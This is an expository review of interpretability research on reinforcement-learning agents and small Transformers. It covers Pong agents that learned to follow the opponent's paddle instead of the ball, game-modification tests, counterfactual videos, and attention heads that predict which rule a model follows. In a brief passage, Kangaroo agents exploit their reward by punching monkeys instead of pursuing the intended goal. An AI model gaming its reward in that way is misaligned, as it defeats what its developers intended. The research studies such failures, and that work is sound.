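In the video game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other side misses. The first to 21 points wins, so an agent's final score (its points minus its opponent's) runs from −21 to 21. Researchers had used Pong as a benchmark for about a decade when *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) showed, using a decision tree, that agents with high scores had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a weakness that nobody had planted.

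### From the screen to a decision tree

The team developed a readable kind of agent called a SCoBot, short for "successive concept bottleneck agent". A concept bottleneck is a stage that passes on only quantities a person can name. A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, with properties such as type, position and size.
2. A set of fixed formulas computes relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
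3. An action selector uses these numbers to choose a joystick action.

In most of the experiments, the extractor read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so it made almost no mistakes.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the team trained a small neural network to select actions, then distilled it into a tree that imitates its choices. As with SYMPOL, the tree itself plays the game.

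The relations keep the tree short. Each test in the tree compares one number with a threshold, so "Is my paddle above the ball?" takes a single test if the tree receives the difference between the two heights. If it receives the heights separately, it needs a long series of tests to approximate this. When the team removed the relations, the tree agents did worse in six of nine games. Neural networks can compute such differences themselves, and they had significant trouble in only one game. A readable tree therefore depends on people supplying useful relations beforehand.

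SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels. In Pong, they averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for deep agents trained with the same algorithm (PPO), and neither score suggested a problem.

### What the Pong tree showed

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's path to a decision at one moment in a game of Pong. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball. They then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay.

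To measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so a straight-line rule based on the paddle's height would account for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height (0.996² ≈ 0.992). An agent that lines up with the opponent will usually be level with the ball. They suggest that the paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

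This correlation shows that the shortcut was available, and anyone could have calculated it without examining an agent. The tree added evidence that a particular agent had used the shortcut. However, a path through the tree describes one decision, and the agent might have used the ball in other situations. The researchers had to change the game to find out how much the agent relied on the opponent.

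### Hiding and freezing the opponent

If the agent follows the opponent, it should fail when the opponent's position is missing or no longer matches the ball's. The team tested this with two versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, called Lazy Enemy, the opponent is visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make such changes by editing the game's memory. Pong stores the opponent's vertical position in two places. Changing one has no effect because the game immediately overwrites it, but changing the other moves the paddle.

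Neither change makes the ball harder to return. Yet when the opponent was invisible, SCoBots and deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Scores dropped slightly less with Lazy Enemy. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while random play scored −20.1.

The SCoBots team then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, which shows that an agent can play well without the opponent's position. They could also play against an invisible opponent, as expected, since they had never received its position.

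This is the clearest successful prediction so far for a game-playing agent. The tree came before the test and pointed to a specific kind of change, and the agents failed when the researchers made that change. A tester could have found the weakness without the tree, because Pong has only three moving objects and hiding the opponent is an easy experiment. Greydanus and colleagues had already claimed, without testing it, that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, which was a reason to try the experiment, but the tree gave researchers a more specific reason.

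### From one tree to other agents

The tree described a SCoBot, but Delfosse and colleagues applied the same prediction to deep agents that had no tree. Saliency maps of those agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible. The researchers argue that the agents' later failures cast doubt on how faithful such maps are.

The maps did correctly highlight the opponent's paddle, since hiding it ruined the agents' play. But an agent that aims the ball past its opponent and one that copies its opponent's movements could both produce maps highlighting the same three objects. The tree distinguished these possibilities because it contained the comparison between the two paddles.

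Maps made during training are ambiguous in the same way. Beylier and colleagues tracked these maps while agents learned custom versions of Pong. The maps first highlighted the displayed scores, then the ball, then the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own. The agents may have begun to use the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball, or they may have been learning to aim past that paddle.

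In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested six training algorithms on Lazy Enemy. DQN, i-DQN, MDQN and C51 learn to estimate the reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

| Algorithm | Score on ordinary Pong | Score on Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

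The prediction held for five of the six agents. It probably held so widely because the shortcut comes from the rules of the game, so any agent trained on Pong can learn it. IMPALA's small drop shows that an agent can learn to play without depending on the shortcut so heavily. Ranking the agents by ordinary score would have put IMPALA second to last, although it was the only one that still beat the lazy opponent.

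### People and agents in simplified games

The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it covered 33 games and included many simplifications. Blüml and colleagues focus on simplifications because people also struggle when a game gets harder, which makes an agent's failure on a harder game less informative. If people do at least as well on the simplified game as on the original but the agent does much worse, the difficulty of the new game cannot be the reason.

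For this comparison, they recruited 160 people and analysed the results of 128, across 15 games. They report that agents, unlike people, consistently performed worse on simpler versions of their games. In Pong, people's average score rose from −15.2 to −12.2 when the opponent became lazy.

These people were not good at Pong. Even after its score collapsed, the PPO agent did about as well as they did on the ordinary game. The comparison therefore shows that people cope better with the change, not that they play better. People also already know a lot about balls and opponents, whereas the agents had learned from only one game.

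The earlier HackAtari paper reports a smaller study, with averages from as few as three people per game. The paper also includes PPO agents trained on the changed games, which help readers interpret a drop in performance.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO agents, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
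| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

People also did worse in the modified version of Boxing, so that change did not make the game simpler. Their average scores rose in the other games, although the improvements in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man were small compared with the spread between players.

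### A shortcut or an unfamiliar situation?

An agent's score can drop for reasons other than a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys and falling coconuts took away their source of points, and they scored nothing. The agents failed because the reward encouraged punching, not because they relied on a misleading cue.

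New agents trained without the monkeys also scored zero, probably because they never reached the joey and so never received a reward to learn from. When Delfosse and colleagues started agents on random floors, some close to the joey, the agents learned to reach it.

Pong is different because agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so a network of the same design can learn to play the changed game well. But the original agents might still have failed because the situation was new to them. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996, so these agents had rarely seen the two far apart and might have reacted badly when they were, even if they normally tracked the ball.

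No edit can fully remove this objection, because researchers have to separate the ball from the opponent to tell which one the agent follows, and that separation is itself unfamiliar to the agent. The agent's movements would be better evidence than its score. An agent that follows the opponent should stop level with the frozen paddle, whereas one that fails only because the situation is unfamiliar might go anywhere. Freezing the opponent is also a cleaner test than hiding it, because a SCoBot's software has to fill in some value for a missing object's position, and the tree may treat that value as a real position.

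A follow-up from 2026 suggests that some drops in other games do come from the way an agent receives its input. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of the same network on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to an anchor, usually the player's character. They measured robustness as the share of performance an agent retains,

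ϱ = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min),

where r_org is the score on the original game, r_var the score on the variation and r_min the lowest possible score. Applied to the table above, this gives 0.23 for PPO in Pong and 0.78 in Freeway.

On the HackAtari variations, the agents that received screen positions lost 30% of their performance, while those that received relative positions lost 4%. An agent that receives screen positions has to learn the same response separately for each place on the screen, so it can fail when familiar objects appear somewhere new, even if it doesn't rely on a misleading cue.

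The researchers could predict part of this result from the input format, without interpreting the trained network. If every object moves by the same amount, the relative positions do not change, so the network receives the same input and must give the same output. Using relative positions would not stop a Pong agent from relying on its shortcut, though, because the opponent's position relative to the player tracks the ball's relative position just as closely.

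### Could the trees have predicted the other failures?

Blüml and colleagues also tested SCoBots and other agents that receive lists of objects. These agents also failed on many of the gameplay changes, so being readable did not make them robust. None of these studies used the trees to predict which other variations would make the agents fail, so the Pong prediction is a single success and the success rate of such predictions has not been measured.

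Such forecasts would be difficult for most games. A tree gives the action for one situation, but a score depends on thousands of actions, each of which affects what the agent sees next. An analyst would have to run the tree in the changed game to get the exact result, which amounts to testing. Pong was unusually easy because most of the agent's play seemed to depend on a single relation.

An analyst might still be able to make a more modest forecast by listing the quantities a tree uses and asking which variations would make each one misleading. In Kangaroo, if the tree responds mainly to monkeys, the analyst could try removing them, although anyone who watched the agent punch monkeys could make the same guess. A tree can also show which changes are harmless. If it does not use colour, recolouring the cars in Freeway cannot affect its decisions, provided the extractor still recognises them.

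The method also works only where people can describe the game as objects and relations. Delfosse and colleagues cite Ms. Pac-Man as a game where this fails, because the agent has to navigate a maze that the list of objects leaves out. All the evidence comes from agents trained on one Atari game at a time, and HackAtari warns that its findings may not carry over to more complex or varied environments.

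The Pong tree pointed to the shortcut in the unchanged game. This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the view that finding shortcuts requires changing the environment. Delfosse and colleagues conclude in that paper that saliency maps are not enough to detect a misaligned agent and that variations of the environment are necessary, and Blüml and colleagues hold that only changing the environment exposes shortcuts. Changing the game was still necessary to confirm that the agent depended on the opponent and to show that deep agents without a tree had the same weakness.

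Changing the game has since become much easier. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory, which mostly means switching things off. With JAXtari, researchers can also move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games usually did worse on modified versions and rarely improved.

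The paper treats these drops as a proxy for how well an agent generalises, but the objection about unfamiliar input applies here too. Some changes would also mislead a person. Someone who had learned to collect a bonus would keep collecting it after it became a penalty, at least until they noticed their score falling.

JAXtari can also train an agent on 100 million steps of pixel-based play in under an hour on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a tester can try every change on a long list, so a decision tree would be most useful for suggesting changes the tester hasn't listed.

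## Showing people how an agent acts in unfamiliar states

A decision tree shows an agent's rule, but people still have to work out what the rule implies in a new situation. It is more direct to put the agent in situations it rarely meets and show people what it does. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) did this with videos in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, then tested whether viewers could predict the agent's behaviour from a new starting point.

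### Steering the agent off its usual route

Videos of ordinary behaviour can be uninformative because a well-trained agent may take almost the same route every time. Suppose an agent always starts in the top-left room of a four-room building and walks straight to its goal without entering the top-right room. No recording shows what the agent would do in that room, so earlier methods that pick out the most informative moments from such recordings can't show it either.

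A developer could place the agent in any state the simulator allows, but many of those states could never occur in use. Frost and colleagues instead use a second policy, the exploration policy, to take the agent somewhere it could actually reach. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let the exploration policy take control for a fixed number of steps.
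3. Return control to the agent and let it finish.
4. Show people videos of what the agent does after it regains control.

The videos are most informative when these new starting points resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. Developers rarely know those in advance, so the researchers aim for an even spread over all reachable states. Developers who expect particular conditions could steer the exploration towards them. The researchers ran their experiments in a simple grid world, where they could write by hand an ideal exploration policy that moves the agent to a randomly chosen reachable state.

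### What viewers could predict

The team recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person watched ten videos of an agent and then answered ten questions. One group saw randomly chosen runs from the agent's usual starting room. Another saw runs containing "critical states", in which the agent most strongly favoured one action. The third group saw runs that began where the exploration policy had left the agent.

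In the first task, participants saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The two wrong videos came from hand-written policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would reach its goal from a given position.

| Videos shown | Correct choice of behaviour (guessing: 33.3%) | Correct prediction of success or failure |
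|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs after exploration | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The improvement on the first task was statistically significant, with ten people in each group, but 36.4% is barely better than guessing. The gap between the groups is large because the other two did far worse than guessing. Those two groups watched videos from a room where the agent did well, so they probably chose the policy that always succeeded. The exploration videos seem to have corrected the impression that the agent always succeeds without helping people predict how it would fail.

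On the second task, the differences between the groups were not significant. Even 69.0% may be a poor score. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the questions were spread evenly across the rooms, a participant who always answered "failure" would have scored 75%.

Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants already had assumptions, such as that an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. They suggest testing the method with developers, who would have more experience and more time to study the videos.

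### Which changes the videos can cover

The researchers also analysed which kinds of distribution shift their method could help with. The table applies their analysis to the delivery robot.

| Change | Example | Would the videos help? |
|---|---|---|
| A new starting point the agent could have reached in training | The robot sets off from a car park on the same campus | Yes |
| A new starting point it could not have reached | The robot sets off inside a fenced yard | Unlikely |
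| A change in the surroundings that hardly affects the agent's internal representation | Someone removes a bench | Yes |
| Different physics everywhere | Ice covers every path | Unlikely |
| Different physics in a few places | One icy patch sends the robot sideways | Only in predicting what it does after the slip |

The user study tested only the first kind of change. The analysis also excludes some of the clearest failures found in games, because an exploration policy can only take the agent to states that its own actions can reach. A CoinRun agent can't move the coin to the middle of a level, and a Pong agent can't make its opponent stand still.

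In the bench example, the videos remain a good guide only if the agent's internal representation stays much the same without the bench, and a developer can't tell whether it does by looking at the campus. Repainting a line might also seem minor to someone who didn't know that the robot followed it.

### Newer studies with people

Some newer user studies report larger gains, but for different tasks. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee from fictional recipes in a small virtual world. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents failed. Seventy people watched the failures and tried to identify what had changed. One group also saw generated images of what the agent would have expected to see before taking the right action. That group identified the change 64.9% of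 the time, compared with 26.5% for the others and about 6% expected from guessing.

The images helped people diagnose a failure they had already seen, which is easier than predicting one. People did worst when the researchers had removed an object the recipe didn't need. Only 27.0% of people who saw the images identified this change, compared with 3.0% of those who didn't. This scenario is the closest to a shortcut, since the agent had apparently come to depend on an object irrelevant to its task.

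In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict the behaviour of an agent that steers around obstacles to a goal while an attacker sometimes forces it to make dangerous moves. Participants had to say what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. For agents without a safety mechanism, participants who saw estimates of reward and risk at single moments averaged 48.1% accuracy. Those who saw a graph summarising the whole policy averaged 60.4%, and adding the estimates to the graph made no difference. However, all the participants had already watched a video of the agent failing under attack. Every group also received some explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved predictions compared with the videos alone.

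Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked people to predict a simulated robot's path through layouts they had not seen. The 39 participants watched demonstrations and then practised in one of three ways: by predicting paths, by also explaining their predictions, or by correcting a wrong path. The type of practice made no significant difference, either immediately or when 30 participants returned about a day later. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, had more success by adapting the demonstrations to each learner. They report that this reduced regret, the reward lost by choosing a worse path than the robot's, by 43% compared with a baseline.

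The robots in Narayan's study always take the path that earns the most reward, so someone who works out the rewards can predict their path in any layout. Participants who reasoned about rewards and costs generally did better than those who copied the demonstrations. The same reasoning could mislead people about a trained network, which may follow a shortcut unrelated to its reward.

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood an agent. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the agent's next action, their more confident answers were less often correct.

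### ReCCoVER: breaking a correlation and comparing policies

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses software instead of human viewers to check whether an agent relies on misleading cues. The method applies to agents that receive a list of named features. In the paper's example, a medical system learns to send patients with arm pain to urgent care because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, and then does the same for someone with a minor arm injury. Arm pain does matter in treating the injury, so the features the system should rely on depend on the situation.

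The method works as follows:

1. **Find critical states.** A state s is critical if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could reach with one action, where V is the reward the agent expects from then on. A taxi that has just reached its passenger is in such a state.
2. **Train policies for comparison.** One network learns several policies at once, each using a different subset of the features.
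3. **Alter the critical states.** The software sets one feature to a new value and leaves the others alone, which breaks its correlation with the features that normally determine it. It keeps only alterations that produce a novel state. Novelty is 1/√n, where n is how often the state occurs in a record of the agent's behaviour, or 1 if it never occurs. With the threshold of 0.9 used in the experiments, a state passes only if it occurs at most once.
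4. **Run all the policies.** The agent and the comparison policies each act for a few steps from the altered state. If the agent does badly and a policy that ignores some feature does much better, the software flags the state.

The comparison guards against false alarms. If moving a taxi's destination to the far side of the map makes the trip impossible in the time allowed, every policy fails, so the agent's failure isn't caused by its choice of features. After the software flags a state, a person examines it and decides where the agent should use different features.

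In the first experiment, Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger to a taxi game. The description usually indicated where the passenger wanted to go. They scrambled the real destination during training so that the agent would learn to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger at one of the four destinations. It flagged no pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

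In the second experiment, a driving agent had learned to copy the vehicle in front and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the light was red, the vehicle in front drove on, and the agent followed. A policy that ignored the other vehicle's actions stopped correctly, although it could not have driven the whole route safely. After the researchers retrained both agents to use the recommended features in the problem situations, the method flagged nothing.

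These experiments show that the method can find a shortcut that its designers planted. The designers also chose the comparison policies by hand, using four of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of 64 for the car. Both selections included a policy that ignored the misleading feature. Someone who didn't suspect that feature might leave out such a policy, and the method could then miss the problem.

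The software tries altering every feature, but people still decide what the features are. For example, an agent that plays CoinRun from pixels has no separate input for the coin's position that the software could change.

### Explaining or testing?

Both methods run the agent under altered conditions, as a tester would. Frost and colleagues' exploration videos showed the agent in the room that participants later made predictions about. A developer could have counted the successes in those runs without asking anyone to predict them. The study therefore measures how well videos communicate test results more than how well they help people predict the agent's performance in advance.

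ReCCoVER gives a reason for a failure as well as a test result. If the taxi fails because it follows the passenger description, it should also fail on other trips where the description is misleading, including untested ones. The experiments didn't test that prediction on full journeys. They ran the taxi for three steps from each altered state and the car for one step.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, argue that analysts arrive at explanations through experiments like these. They trained two agents to find a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In one agent's training, the type of floor always indicated the correct side. Both agents almost always found the pill when the floor matched its side in the usual way. When the researchers placed the pill on a random side, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time and the other only about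 half the time. Changing the floor confirmed that the less successful agent was following it.

The explanation "this agent follows the floor" is useful because it also applies to mazes the researchers haven't tried. But they had to suspect that the floor mattered before they could test it. Déletang and colleagues say the main challenge is finding the right hypotheses and experiments, and admit that the floor was unusually easy to spot.

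Another of their experiments shows the risk of extrapolating from a few tests. They trained an agent to collect rewards that were always in the southern part of a room, then moved the reward. The agent collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. Someone who had tested only the south and west would have known that performance dropped, but could easily have underestimated the drop in the east and north.

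### Predicting behaviour that nobody has tested

Prediction is most valuable when running the agent is expensive or impossible. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, predict failures from the log of an agent's training. Their software learns how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond, then imagines several episodes from a new starting configuration, such as a parking layout. The failure score for configuration c is

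s(c) = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t p_k,t · y_k,t,

where K is the number of imagined episodes, p_k,t is the probability that episode k ends at step t, and y_k,t is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. If an imagined episode has a 50% chance of ending at each of two steps, with failure chances of 0.2 and 0.8, it contributes 0.5.

The team tested this on agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive along a road. The method ranked failures above successes more accurately than earlier predictors on all five out-of-distribution test sets, which included unfamiliar parking spaces and roads with more bends. When used to choose which cases to run, its best versions found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures on the three tasks than the best alternatives did with the same number of simulator runs. The method doesn't explain why an agent fails, and it covers only changes that its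 list of configuration settings can describe.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and retrained many of them on a second object. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

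The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

A score difference of 1 gives a probability of about 73%. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. A sample of an agent's choices was therefore enough to predict most of the others without looking inside the network.

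Brown and Young also predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model simulates how a few variables representing the agent's preferences change as training rewards one object and then another. It predicted well even for types of training history absent from the data used to fit it. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, which helps to explain why the history matters. A developer can use the model without running the new agent on the new pairs, but first has to fit it to choices that similar agents made in earlier tests.

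## Attention patterns that predict which rule a Transformer follows on new data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues looked inside hundreds of small networks while the networks processed familiar inputs, and used what they saw to predict how each one would treat a new kind of input. Brown and Young, by contrast, predicted their agents' goals without looking inside the networks.

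The networks were Transformers, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or single symbols, and updates its internal representation of each one layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head gives each token read so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. The weights are easy to read, so researchers often treat them as an explanation of what the model is doing. Researchers have long disputed whether this is justified, partly because models often don't need any particular attention pattern.

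### Two rules that agree in training

In the main task, a model reads a string of brackets and answers "true" or "false". Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. Two rules fit the training data for a string of length n:

- **Counting rule:** answer "true" if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting rule:** answer "true" if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

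The second condition means that no bracket closes before another has opened. The string `())(` separates the two rules.

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two opening and two closing brackets, so the counting rule gives "true". The nesting rule gives "false" because at position 3 the string has closed more brackets than it has opened. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

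The researchers trained each model on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, repeated five times. Half of the strings satisfied both rules, like `()(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()))`, so a model could score perfectly with either rule. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like `())(`, on which the rules disagree. The researchers counted "false" as the correct answer, so a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%. Because both rules fit the training data, counting would be a failure only if the developer had wanted nesting.

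In the second task, a model had to turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary always produced the same question. The two rules produce different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The grammatical question starts with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't".

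### Three kinds of behaviour, one of them unexpected

For the bracket task, Li and colleagues trained 270 models. They varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the weight decay (none, weak or stronger), a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. For each of these 18 combinations, they trained 15 models by pairing each of five random seeds for the starting weights with each of three for the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as its training data.

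The researchers then plotted the models so that those with similar answers on the new strings appeared close together. One cluster followed the counting rule and another leaned towards the nesting rule. A third cluster of 18 models gave nearly identical answers that matched neither rule. These models answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the new strings began with a closing bracket.

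The models' answers on familiar strings could not have revealed this first-symbol rule. It would get only about three quarters of those strings right, so the models must have used something better on them. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Weight decay tends to remove unused parts of a network, and all 18 models had one layer and were trained without it. One-layer models that ended up counting also often passed through a stage with about 55% accuracy on the new strings. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not locate the leftover part inside a network.

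The researchers see the clusters as evidence that models follow distinct rules instead of varying continuously. That fits the one-layer models better than the deeper ones. Of the 66 models that scored exactly 0%, 61 had one layer. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule, most two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Only 28 models reached 90%, and only three rejected every new string. Just over half of all the models scored below 20% or above 80%, which means many of the rest followed neither main rule consistently.

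Similar clusters had appeared in ordinary text classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) compared models fine-tuned on the same data by averaging their weights in different proportions. The averaged models still worked well when the originals came from the same cluster, but had much higher errors when they came from different clusters. On one task, the models in one cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, while those in another relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure.

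For the question task, Li and colleagues analysed 79 larger models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, trained using a procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). The models differed almost only in their random seeds. All had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, but in new sentences one group moved the first auxiliary and the other moved the main auxiliary.

### Looking for the rule in the attention weights

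Earlier work gave some evidence that a network's internals could show whether it had learned a nested structure. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained models with two to ten layers and found that those of medium depth generalised best. They measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each model did with its training sentences. The medium-depth models scored highest on this measure, but neither the size of the weights nor the concentration of attention distinguished them from the others.

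That measure helped to choose a depth. Li and colleagues wanted to predict the behaviour of individual models, so they examined each attention head at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Let a(j) be the weight that a head gives to symbol j from that position. The head favours violations on a string if there is some threshold t > 0 such that

a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j).

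In other words, every violation gets more attention than every other bracket. For `())(`, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 would meet this condition, with the remaining 0.3 going to the start and end markers. If the first and third brackets swapped weights, no threshold would separate the violation from the other brackets. A head can also separate the two kinds of position by giving every non-violation more attention than every violation.

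The team called a head hierarchical if its weights did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Most such heads were of one of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** consistently give more attention to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** favour violations if the last bracket is a violation, and non-violations otherwise.

Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and deeper models had none in their first layer.

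For the question task, the researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model began its question. A head qualified if it gave that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head.

### How well the heads predict the rule

The prediction is that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as following the rule if it scored above 50%. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% followed the rule. But only 68% of the models that followed the rule had one, so the absence of these heads is much weaker evidence than their presence.

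Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a model learns, and a developer knows both without examining the network. The researchers therefore tested three predictors on models not used to fit them. The first was the presence of a hierarchical head. The second used general attention statistics that do not refer to violations, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The third used only the training settings. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a random model from the nesting cluster above a random model from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

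| Predictor | New models, settings seen before | New models, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the researchers fitted the predictors to 150 random models and tested them on the other 120. The training settings were by far the best predictor. About a third of the cases were easy for every predictor, because they were one-layer models, which never learn the nesting rule and never have hierarchical heads. In the second column, the researchers held out all 30 models that shared a depth and weight decay. The settings alone then did little better than guessing, but the attention patterns still helped. Attention patterns were therefore most useful for a kind of model that nobody had yet tested on new strings.

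The general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so making the prediction did not require people to understand what the heads were doing. The advantage of the heads is that people can tell from the nesting rule to look for attention to violations, whereas the statistical predictor had to learn what to look for from other models whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

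For the question task, 76% of models with the relevant head used the main auxiliary on new sentences, and 85% of models that used the main auxiliary had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models used the main auxiliary. Always predicting the main auxiliary would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on whether a model had the head. The improvement is small, although the team found that the link between the head and behaviour held across a range of thresholds.

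A direct test would have been far easier than either method in both tasks. An analyst must already know the nesting rule to look for violations of it, and someone who knows both candidate rules can simply test the model on `())(`. The heads correctly indicated that one-layer models would not follow the nesting rule, but could not distinguish the 18 models that followed the first-symbol rule from those that counted. The researchers discovered the first-symbol models by running the models on new strings.

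Each prediction also applies only to the model as it was when examined. Murty and colleagues found that models can switch to a hierarchical rule long after their accuracy on familiar data has stopped improving. On tests where earlier researchers had reported less than 20% accuracy, longer training raised the average to 80%. A developer who continues training a model would need to examine it again.

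### Disabling the heads that predict the rule

The natural explanation for these results is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this on the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all preceding tokens, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This ablation did not make the task impossible, because a Transformer can in principle check brackets with uniform attention.

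When attention patterns were removed, models with violation-detecting heads became less accurate on the new strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule, but models with sign-matching heads became more accurate. Even so, sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule about as well as violation-detecting heads did. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), first reported that observation could predict behaviour in this task.

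Disabling all the heads at once does not show which one caused the change, as Li and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their study. The revised version adds experiments that disable one head at a time and others that replace each head's weights with their average over the new strings. The pattern was the same, though single heads had weaker effects.

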